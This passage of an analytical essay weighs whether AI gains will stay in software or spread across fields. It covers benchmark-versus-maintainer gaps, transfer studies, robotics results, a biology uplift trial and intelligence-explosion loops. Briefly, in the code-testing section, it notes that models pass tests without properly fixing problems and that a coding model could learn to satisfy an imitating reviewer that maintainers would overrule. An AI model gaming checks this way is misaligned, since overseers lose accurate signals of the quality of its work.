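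Reed illustrates this with a board game, Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning his strategy for each twelve-hour game, and his plans are useless about five minutes after the game starts. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander's idea that the only worthwhile test of an AI's ability to run restaurants is to let it open one. A laboratory could open a thousand restaurants at once, but if it takes a year to see which succeed, the laboratory gets one round of results a year.

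This objection requires simulations to be very accurate. Human managers can't predict customers' preferences either, and an AI could outperform them just by making slightly better guesses and correcting its mistakes sooner. Flight simulators leave out much of real flying, but pilots still learn useful skills from them. The objection is strongest where small errors in the simulation add up, as in a long negotiation or a war.

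Reed argues persuasively that an AI needs contact with the world to become good at everything, but he doesn't show that it needs much contact or that getting it would take very long. AI companies already have customers in many industries, although some of those customers won't share their data. If Reed is right that deployment is necessary, broad progress will depend partly on how fast businesses adopt AI, and the owners of detailed records of real work will be in a strong bargaining position.

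### Code that passes the tests

The gap between a test and real work also exists in software. Reed's example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from public software projects. An agent proposes a change to the code, which counts as a solution if it passes the benchmark's tests. In an actual project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) reads the change and decides whether to accept it.

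METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether project maintainers would accept AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench's automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% got an adjusted score of 50%.

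Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program, and some passed the tests without properly fixing the original problem.

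Test scores and the number of acceptable changes both rose in METR's data, so these results don't support Reed's suggestion that test scores can rise alone. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference is uncertain and largely disappears if one counts only the models that were the best when they came out.

The models also couldn't revise their work after getting comments, as human programmers normally can. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate is probably lower for current models.

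The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions, which works out to about 16% of the whole benchmark. METR found this error in only one of 27 problems, but it hadn't focused on the problems that models kept failing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* gives one reason for such errors. Programmers often write tests for one particular change, and a different solution can fail them even if it works.

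Automatic checks therefore capture what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls "a narrow notion of quality", even in a field that suits them unusually well. Some of the quality they miss may not matter for a self-improvement loop. For example, code that runs a calculation quickly on a chip is useful even if it is ugly. But a laboratory's main codebase has to remain usable through many later changes, which no quick test can check.

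Developers could train models on maintainers' decisions instead of tests alone. That would bring the score closer to real quality, but each decision takes some of a skilled person's time. Another model could learn to imitate the maintainers, so that checking code would again take little of people's time, but the coding model could then learn to write code that the imitating model accepts and the maintainers would reject.

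## Whether gains carry over to other mental work

Automatic checks miss some of what makes code good, and would miss even more of what makes a diagnosis or contract good. But a model may not need to practise a skill directly to improve at it. Practice on mathematics or code could teach general habits, such as splitting a problem into parts and checking each step. Researchers can test this by training a model in one field and measuring its performance in others.

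### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model fresh from pretraining, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned to imitate long worked solutions from a larger model. These are their scores in percent:

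| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
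| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all the other scores, while imitation sharply lowered several of them. Huan and colleagues found the same difference among more than 20 reasoning models from other developers. In most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains hadn't carried over to other fields, but they carried over much more often in models trained by reinforcement learning.

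The spread of gains is less impressive than it first appears, because the largest ones came on tests where the original model did very poorly. Both copies improved by nearly the same amount in planning, so the original probably failed to do something basic, such as reasoning before answering or giving the answer in the expected form. In medicine, which mostly tests knowledge, the gain was under three points.

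Huan and colleagues also compared percentage gains. The average gain on four everyday language tests was 29% as large as the gain in mathematics, but almost nine-tenths of it came from CoQA, where the score nearly tripled from a very low start. Scores on the other three tests rose by an average of 8%, compared with 176% in mathematics (arithmetic).

Conversation is a harder case because it often has no correct answer to check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They trained another copy on 5,000 chat requests, using a reward model that had learned from people's preferences to grade whole answers.

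Training on mathematics raised a model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems included almost no programming. Chat training raised it to 82.3%, and nearly matched mathematics training on an ordinary mathematics test. The two kinds of training differed greatly in their effect on open-ended conversation, as measured by AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with another model's. The original model won 4.3% of the time, compared with 29.9% after mathematics training and 61.2% after chat training.

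Training on 46 times as many checkable questions, covering many subjects, didn't close the gap, and that model scored only 30.3%. Using the reward model on mathematics problems didn't help much either, so closing the gap seems to require both open-ended requests and a scorer that can judge the whole answer.

The conversation result is limited because chat training came close to training for the test. AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, and the reward model had also learned preferences. A preferred answer isn't necessarily better advice. Still, the experiment shows that gains can carry over much better in one direction than in the other, and that a laboratory training models only on checkable work would miss much of what people want from a conversation.

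### Learning a skill or bringing it out

Some of this apparent transfer may come from skills the models already had. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and code, which is very little practice for learning to program. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, code and science improved when the model trained on other subjects, but logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with practice on those same tasks. The paper suggests that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science in depth, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring that knowledge out.

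If so, these experiments are a poor guide to what more coding practice would do for a frontier model. Its developers have already brought out much of what it learned in pretraining, so that gain is no longer available.

The results also vary a lot between experiments. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) finds that mathematics training helps with puzzles but often makes coding worse, the opposite of what Huan and Yin found. Code training improved most other test results for a model that already followed instructions, but a model fresh from pretraining picked up the rigid format of code and sometimes gave answers the scorer couldn't read. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), two small models trained on mathematics held steady or improved slightly at coding and general reasoning.

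*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares all twelve ways of training a model in one of four fields and testing it in another. The fields are mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL, the language for querying databases. In nine of the twelve, the trained model beat the original on the minimum accuracy that the statistics can guarantee, which is lower than an ordinary score. Training on mathematics helped the other fields most, but training on those fields did little for mathematics and sometimes made it slightly worse. Guaranteed accuracy on SQL stayed below 13% whichever other field the model had trained on, even code, though writing SQL is a kind of programming.

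One explanation for such uneven results is that transfer depends on how similar the reasoning is between fields. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) labels the steps in models' reasoning and measures how much the mix of steps differs between fields, with zero meaning no difference. Mathematics and code differ by 0.18, only slightly more than two sets of mathematics problems differ on average, while code and tasks that depend on specialist knowledge differ by 0.69. Larger models were no better at carrying their gains over to other fields, which suggests that scale alone may not fix the problem.

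*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) also traces failures to the strategies that training rewards. A model can raise its training score with a strategy that is useless elsewhere, so the paper proposes mixing in other problems that reward a more general strategy. This suggests that developers can increase transfer by choosing training tasks carefully, though they would need tests in other fields to know whether they had succeeded.

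### Learning to use tools

Much office work is a series of actions in different programs, so a model's exam scores are a limited guide to how well it can do that work. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, studied whether training a model as a coding agent improves its use of other tools, and their results conflict.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on only code and web search did not improve scores on three benchmarks of general tool use, including simulated customer service. Scores rose substantially after reinforcement learning on artificial tasks involving many other tools, such as looking up restaurants and transport for a trip. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that training Xiaomi's model on about 120,000 coding environments also improved its performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

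DeepSeek's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on code and search, because the model trained on them was a separate release that may have differed in other ways. Xiaomi's claim comes from a single training run, with no comparison run that used the same compute on another field. So neither result shows how much coding practice would help a different model.

Xiaomi trained its model on other skills directly instead of relying on transfer. Besides the coding tasks, it built 200,000 tasks for search and general tool use. It trained specialist models in separate fields, then trained one student model to match each specialist in that specialist's field. On most tests, the student came within about a point of the best specialist or did better. But its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, so combining skills did reduce performance on some work.

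Practice with one set of tools can help with others, though. DeepSeek's model improved on benchmarks whose tools weren't used in its reinforcement learning. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), training on about 2,000 tasks in simulated software raised a model's score on simulated retail customer service from 74.0% to 83.8%, and its score on another tool benchmark from 35.0% to 42.8%. Its scores in mathematics, science and coding held steady or rose slightly. A company could therefore train a model in general tool use once, then add what is specific to accounting or insurance, instead of training it on every program an office uses.

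### One number for every ability

If gains spread widely, a model that does well on one test should also do well on very different ones. This is what benchmark scores look like, and the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They give each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale:

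score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The number *α* determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 2.65 and an *α* of 4, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 about 1.5%.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The fit is good, but the method assumes one number per model, and Ho and colleagues say that real abilities can't be reduced to one. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images.

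Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in models' benchmark scores without fixing the number of patterns in advance. The largest, a tendency to do well or badly on everything, accounts for about half the variation in scores. A much weaker one separates models that are good at agent tasks but poor at vision and mathematics from those with the opposite profile. A colleague of the author recognised the first group as Claude models.

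Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score higher in software than their general index would suggest. Their deficit in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general index in mathematics. Anthropic has put great effort into coding, and if gains from coding practice had carried over freely to mathematics, the earlier models shouldn't have had such a deficit.

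Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general pattern. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores.

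Suppose a company releases a model each year, training it separately in law and programming. Over three years, the models score 10%, 30% and 50% in law, and 20%, 40% and 60% in programming. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, although neither skill helped the other. Increasing training compute could also make the scores rise together, because a larger model trained on more text learns more of both subjects.

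Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that comparing models from very different years raises these correlations, because a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed scores on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026, using the 96 model versions with complete results. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid professional work or agent tasks. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and for 59.6% after Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by adjusting for each model's release date.

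So models released at about the same time still tend to be good or bad at many things together. The size of the adjustment is very uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The remaining pattern doesn't prove transfer, because a rich company can train its model better in every field than a poor one can. Zhu also adjusted for training compute, but he had figures for only 58 models, and the results didn't show that compute explained the rest.

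The professional benchmarks didn't form a separate group by the test Zhu chose in advance. A model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on a professional one, and allowing for several abilities raised this only to 81%. This is evidence that professional work isn't improving quite separately from academic tests. It is weaker evidence on whether coding helps, because one of the four professional benchmarks tests command-line work, and the others also have results that someone can score.

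### How far other work lags

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare because some benchmarks are harder. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports late-2025 scores for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro of 95% on competition mathematics and 36.4% on Tool-Decathlon, a set of long tasks in realistic software. These scores don't show that the model was two and a half times as good at mathematics as at using software. Time horizons give a fairer comparison because they measure every task by how long it takes a person.

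METR compared horizons across fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more, which were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates a screen much as a person does, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR had less reliable data for these fields than for its own software tasks, so the ratios are rough.

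If horizons double every four months, a 40-fold gap takes 21 months to close and a 100-fold gap takes 27, so computer use was about two years behind software. If both kept doubling at that rate, computer use would improve very quickly but stay two years behind. Narrow acceleration would widen the gap, because software would speed up and computer use wouldn't.

The similar growth rates aren't good evidence of transfer, because companies train models directly on computer use, using purchased copies of websites and office programs. They also buy routine office tasks for training, so professional tests such as GDPval have the same problem. Rising scores show that models are getting better at this work, but not whether training on code contributed.

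A better test would measure something developers hadn't trained for. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer. It places a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

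The last figure comes from the foundation's standard software, which it uses to compare models under the same conditions. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long task. Anyone who had cited the March result as proof that these models couldn't cope with unfamiliar problems had to reconsider within six months.

But companies can still train models for new games. Each game has fixed rules and a definite result, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones with automatic scoring. OpenAI publicised its ARC-AGI-3 result, so it was at least paying attention to the benchmark, and outsiders can't tell how much training on similar games helped. The rise shows that rapid gains extend beyond code and mathematics to exploring a small, unfamiliar world with clear feedback. It is weaker evidence about jobs where it takes months to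 find out whether the work was good.

Persuasion has no equivalent of a proof checker or unit tests, so AI's success at it is harder to reconcile with the view that gains will stay in software. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

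This probably doesn't come from coding practice. Training data contains an enormous number of arguments, and training on people's preferences rewards clear, agreeable answers that suit the reader. A company could also train for persuasion directly, because a donation gives a definite result within minutes. The study does show that AI can surpass experts at work that is social and has no correct answer. Fields far from software can still provide plenty of quick feedback.

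### Months, years or one skill at a time

Many people who expect broad acceleration accept that current models are uneven. They distinguish knowledge and practised skill, which psychologists call crystallised intelligence, from the ability to work out something new, called fluid intelligence. Models have a great deal of crystallised intelligence, which can make their fluid intelligence look stronger than it is. Some still expect AI to surpass humans at everything about three months to four years after it fully automates AI research.

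Part of their case is extrapolation from ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that models are also getting better at unfamiliar tasks. The rest is that a huge number of automated researchers, each as good as the best human researchers, could look for a method that lets models learn a new job from a few examples. If they found one, models wouldn't need separate training for each profession.

This argument can look circular. If the automated researchers are strong mainly because they have practised AI research, it isn't clear why they would discover the kind of general learning they lack. Defenders answer that most AI research consists of trying the obvious next ideas and keeping what works, which doesn't require much originality. Automating that work would also free human researchers to concentrate on the hard part.

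The answer removes the circularity, but it doesn't support a timeline of months. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on promising ideas after weak experiments, which is a serious fault in a search for a new way of learning. Later models may overcome this fault, but they would still face the problem Reed raised of telling a good learning method from a bad one without varied real work to test them on.

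People also disagree about whether skill at short tasks carries over to long projects. One side argues that someone who had only done varied eight-hour assignments could probably learn to manage a year-long project while doing it. The other side points out that good researchers have usually completed several long projects already, and that students who have written only short essays struggle with a long one. If models can't learn during a project, developers will have to give them practice on long tasks, which are slow to run and hard to score.

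The opposing view is that developers pay for each skill separately. If so, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." The author still expects models to keep improving quite generally for as long as the money lasts, and he sees no limit in principle to how many skills developers could train.

The training experiments support a position between these views, suggesting that training often improves more than the task it targets. Training on simulated tools helps with unfamiliar tools, and training on mathematics often helps with science. The gains are much less dependable when the new work calls for different knowledge or a different kind of judgement. Nobody has published a controlled experiment of this kind on a frontier model, so gains may carry over more widely in those models.

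Automated research could also make each skill much easier to teach to a model. Agents could build practice environments for hundreds of occupations at once, find where a model fails, and write new tasks to correct the failures. Broad gains could then follow within a few years even if practice on code didn't help a model with insurance. Reed's objection still applies where the agents can't tell good work from bad. They could build and check a simulated claims department fairly quickly, but they would need records of real cases, or have to wait for new ones, to learn which disputed claims would fail in court.

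## Robots, laboratories and chip factories

A robot learning to do physical work also has to find out what happens in the real world. It starts with much less to learn from than a model learning insurance law, because people have written far more about the law than about how to move their hands.

The economics blog Noahpinion remarks that few people expected AI to reach mathematicians before truck drivers. Roboticists had more reason to expect it. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving was difficult or impossible. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

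The usual explanation is evolution. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the skills people find easiest are the ones their ancestors needed to survive, which aren't necessarily simple. Human ancestors didn't need to play chess, so people are bad at it, and a program that beats the world champion isn't especially hard to write.

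That explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard, but not how long those tasks will stay hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models to control robots, attributes the paradox mainly to a shortage of data. Computers do badly when programmers have to spell out a skill by hand, but much better when they can learn it from enough examples. Machine vision improved enormously once models could learn from captioned pictures on the web. But people don't post instructions for how to move your arm when scrubbing a greasy pan, because they all know how to do it and can't put it into words.

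### Collecting movements

Developers therefore have to record physical skills themselves. Usually a person steers a robot through a task while a computer stores the camera images and movements, so an hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's time. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, says that robot datasets have historically been several orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models. Robot datasets have grown from tens of thousands of recorded attempts to tens of thousands of hours. Recording fifty thousand hours would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, and would still produce a tiny dataset compared with the text on the internet.

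Videos of people working are much easier to find, but they don't record how hard a hand grips or exactly where each finger goes. LiberAI (2026), a robotics company, reports that 10,000 hours of recordings from a sensor glove prepared a model for robot tasks better than 2 million hours of web video did. The company makes the glove, so it has an interest in this result, but the 200-fold difference in hours is large enough to take the result seriously.

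Practice is slow too. A robot that attempted a task every five minutes, day and night, would need almost ten years to make a million attempts. A hundred robots could do it in about five weeks, but somebody would have to buy them, repair them and reset the task after each attempt.

Simulated robots can practise much faster than real ones, but the simulation is always slightly wrong. Roboticists call this the gap between simulation and reality. If a simulated shirt slides a little too easily, the robot may learn a grip that fails on a real one. Liquids, soft materials and anything that breaks are especially hard to simulate.

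### What robots can do

Robots have improved quickly despite all this. The table shows some of the strongest results from Physical Intelligence, including those in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), and from LiberAI. It also includes a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

| System | Tasks and conditions | Success rate |
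|---|---|---|
| Model based on π0.6, December 2025 | Household challenges, with under nine hours of new data for most | 52% |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Tasks included in its training | Often above 90% |
| π0.7, April 2026 | New tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot | 60% to 80% |
| Liber-0, November 2026 | 60 tasks with no robot demonstrations of them | 36% (10.5% on the hardest 20) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid | 61% |

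The tasks differ too much for the rows to show which system is best.

The roboticist Benjie Holson published the 15 household challenges in September 2025 and expected them to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robots used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a sock inside out, though they failed about half the time. A version of the model without the company's earlier robot training never succeeded, so practice at other physical tasks helped with these.

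Practice can make robots more reliable. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a model that learned from its own attempts on real robots, with people grading the results and stepping in to correct mistakes. This training more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks. Robots running the model made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

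Its successor, π0.7, can handle some tasks it wasn't deliberately trained to do. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Given a single instruction, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person told it each step, and after training on those instructions it could generate the steps itself. The company later found two recordings in its data of a robot closing an air fryer, so the task wasn't wholly new. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks are new to the model.

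General language models have recently overtaken systems designed for robots. They rank first and second in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index of robot-control systems. Playground credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with a more than ninefold rise in relative capability in three months, compared with a 2.4-fold rise in the year before.

This index measures the odds of beating an older robot model, π0, and the leader's odds are now about 104 to 1. A ninefold rise to that level raised its chance of winning only from about 92% to 99% (arithmetic). Playground has another measure that is easier to interpret, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

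This is the best evidence against a lasting lag in physical skill. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year and then improved sharply when better general models came out. But three months is a short period, and, as with ARC-AGI-3, the developers may have trained their models on similar tasks.

### Compared with people

Ai and colleagues directly compared π0.7 with people at folding shirts using a pair of industrial arms. Ten experienced robot operators, who had never used those arms for this task, steered them and succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7, which had never trained on folding laundry with those arms, succeeded 80% of the time.

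So the model controlled the arms about as well as experts did on their first attempts. But people using their own hands would rarely fail to fold a shirt. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from the robot's body, which better software can't change. In Holson's challenges, for example, Physical Intelligence couldn't attempt one task because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

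A 90% success rate is also less useful than it sounds. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting through ten steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 90%. Robots can often recover from a mistake such as dropping a sock, but not from one that breaks something, such as dropping a glass.

Language models have particular trouble controlling a robot's hands. In Artificial Analysis's test, all nine models could steer a simulated humanoid through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. When they lifted a box onto a shelf, they always squeezed it between the robot's palms. Seven of the nine broke a dish after being told it was fragile.

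They are also slow. In a separate experiment by Robocurve with real robot arms, Astra took a median of four minutes to stand three bottles upright, even with improved control software. A person can do that in a few seconds. Slow robots can still be useful if they work all night and cost little to run, but a factory would need many more robots than people to match the output of its human staff.

### Advice in a laboratory

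A model doesn't need a robot if a person can follow its instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works for beginners. In the study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five biology tasks. About half, chosen at random, could use leading models from mid-2025 as well as the internet. The others had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

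The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher completion rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

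The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. That fits Physical Intelligence's explanation of the paradox, since a video of someone's hands can show things that are hard to describe.

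Newer models might change the result. The 2025 models often got technical details wrong in ways a beginner couldn't easily notice, and later models should make fewer such mistakes. A model watching through a camera could also point out errors as they happened, and people now have more practice at getting useful answers from AI. But even with perfect advice, beginners would still need to spend some of the eight weeks practicing manual skills.

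The result may also understate how much AI helps experts. Trained technicians can spot bad advice and already have the manual skills, so they may lack better ideas instead. This matters for self-improvement because trained staff would carry out an AI's experiments in a chip factory.

### Three kinds of explosion

Slow robots don't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and everything else that doesn't require more computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and ASML, so the same factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport raw materials and build and run the factories to produce more chips.

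These give three kinds of explosion:

- A **software explosion** needs only better software.
- An **AI-technology explosion** needs better software and better chips, but people can still do the physical work.
- A **full-stack explosion** also needs AI and robots to expand the whole industrial chain.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in that order. They give the AI-technology explosion about a 75% chance of accelerating once AI does all the relevant work, and the full-stack explosion about 90%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. Both figures are higher than their 50% for software alone, partly because loops that are too weak separately can accelerate together. These are rough judgements, but they imply that progress could still accelerate through the broader loops if the software loop failed to do so alone.

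Their optimism about chips has some historical support. Each doubling of research on computing hardware has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Thorstad's figures for Moore's law imply nearly the same return, since an eighteenfold increase in research (about 4.2 doublings) sustained about 21.5 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip.

However, that research involved equipment and physical experiments as well as thinking, and AI would directly multiply only the thinking. A lack of physical experiments could slow chip research, just as a lack of experimental compute could slow AI research. Davidson and colleagues accept that the return on thinking alone would be lower, and would fall further as chips approached physical limits.

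The case for the production loop is simpler. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in their design then raises the return above one, unless raw materials become much harder to get. But this requires robots that can do every job in the production chain, and today's best language models can't load a washing machine in simulation.

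The loops also differ in how far they could go. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could improve by about 12 factors of ten before reaching physical limits, chip technology by 6, and chip production by 5 using energy captured on Earth. All three estimates are very uncertain. If the software limit were much closer, further progress would soon depend on factories.

### From a training run to a power plant

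The loops also differ greatly in how long they take to go around. Apart from the general figure for power plants, these times come from Davidson and colleagues:

| Step | Time needed now |
|---|---|
| Improving a finished model through post-training | As little as a day for some changes |
| Training a new frontier model | About three months |
| Making a new chip design in existing factories | Weeks to begin, and about a year to match the existing stock of chips |
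| Bringing new manufacturing technology into a factory | Months |
| Building a new chip factory | Years |
| Building a large power plant | Usually years |

If a chip factory takes three years to build, a laboratory could finish 12 consecutive three-month training runs before the factory made its first chip. During a fast software explosion, the supply of chips would therefore depend mostly on factories that companies had already built or started building.

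That supply is already growing quickly. Davidson and colleagues based their one-year figure on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which was doubling about every 12 months. Cunningham and colleagues use a growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year for the world's stock of AI chips, which implies a doubling every seven months. Even at that rate, a 100,000-fold increase would take nearly ten years. Some of the growth may come from factories switching from other products to AI chips, and that switching can't go on forever.

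More processors help only if there is enough memory to supply them with data and enough electricity to run them. If the number of chips doubled every year but the electricity available to them grew by only 50%, after two years there would be four times as many chips and 2.25 times as much power. About 44% of the chips would then have to stay switched off unless each one used less electricity. AI can design more efficient chips, but it can't quickly provide the turbines, transformers and grid connections for a new power plant.

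A single supplier can also delay the whole chain. ASML's machines for printing advanced chips use mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Noahpinion says if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No one person at Zeiss knows how to make them, because the method is a set of small tricks spread among many employees, some of whom may not realise they are using one. An AI couldn't learn the method by reading, since nobody has written it down.

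### What better software could speed up

One reply is that a huge improvement in software would shorten these delays, starting with the time robots need to learn. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot's control model improved with feedback from a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next in a scene. The average success rate on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, though the robot still failed slightly more than half the time on one of them. But a world model learns from recordings of real events, so it can get more accurate as robots collect more data, and AI researchers could improve the learning method.

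Better software can also improve the performance of existing robots. Before Robocurve improved Astra's control software, the arms needed a median of 16.6 minutes to stand up the three bottles and succeeded in five of ten attempts. New tools, developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, let Astra adjust the speed and send several commands without waiting for a new model response each time. With the same robot and model, it then succeeded in all ten attempts, and the cost of running the model fell from about $164 to $13 per attempt. This is a small example of progress in coding leading directly to progress in physical work.

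Factories could benefit too. Noahpinion suggests using smart glasses, gloves and sensors to record everything workers do, so that AI can find the unwritten tricks and propose small improvements. Many would fail, but the factory could quickly adopt the ones that worked. This seems plausible for a company improving its own process, but it would be less help to a competitor, which can't put sensors in Zeiss's workshop.

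Choosing better experiments reduces the number of rounds needed but not the length of each one. Suppose a chip company needs 12 rounds of tests to perfect a new process, and each takes a month. An AI that chose the tests well might need only four rounds, which would save eight months. Running more tests at once might save another month or two. But if the silicon takes a month to pass through the factory's machines, the company still has to wait a month for each result. The same is true of growing cells, hardening concrete and testing whether a part wears out.

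Davidson and colleagues think even chip production might eventually become very fast. They note that a fruit fly population can double in days, and that each new fly has a brain, which is a kind of computing hardware. They accept that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs and that more flexible hardware might take longer to make. The example shows that no law of physics rules out such rapid growth, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a chip factory that reproduces the way flies do.

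Robots that could build a factory in weeks would first have to be built in existing factories, with parts from existing suppliers and power from the existing grid. Better software could make that first round of production more efficient, but much of it would still run at the speed of today's industry.

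## What each picture implies for catastrophic risk

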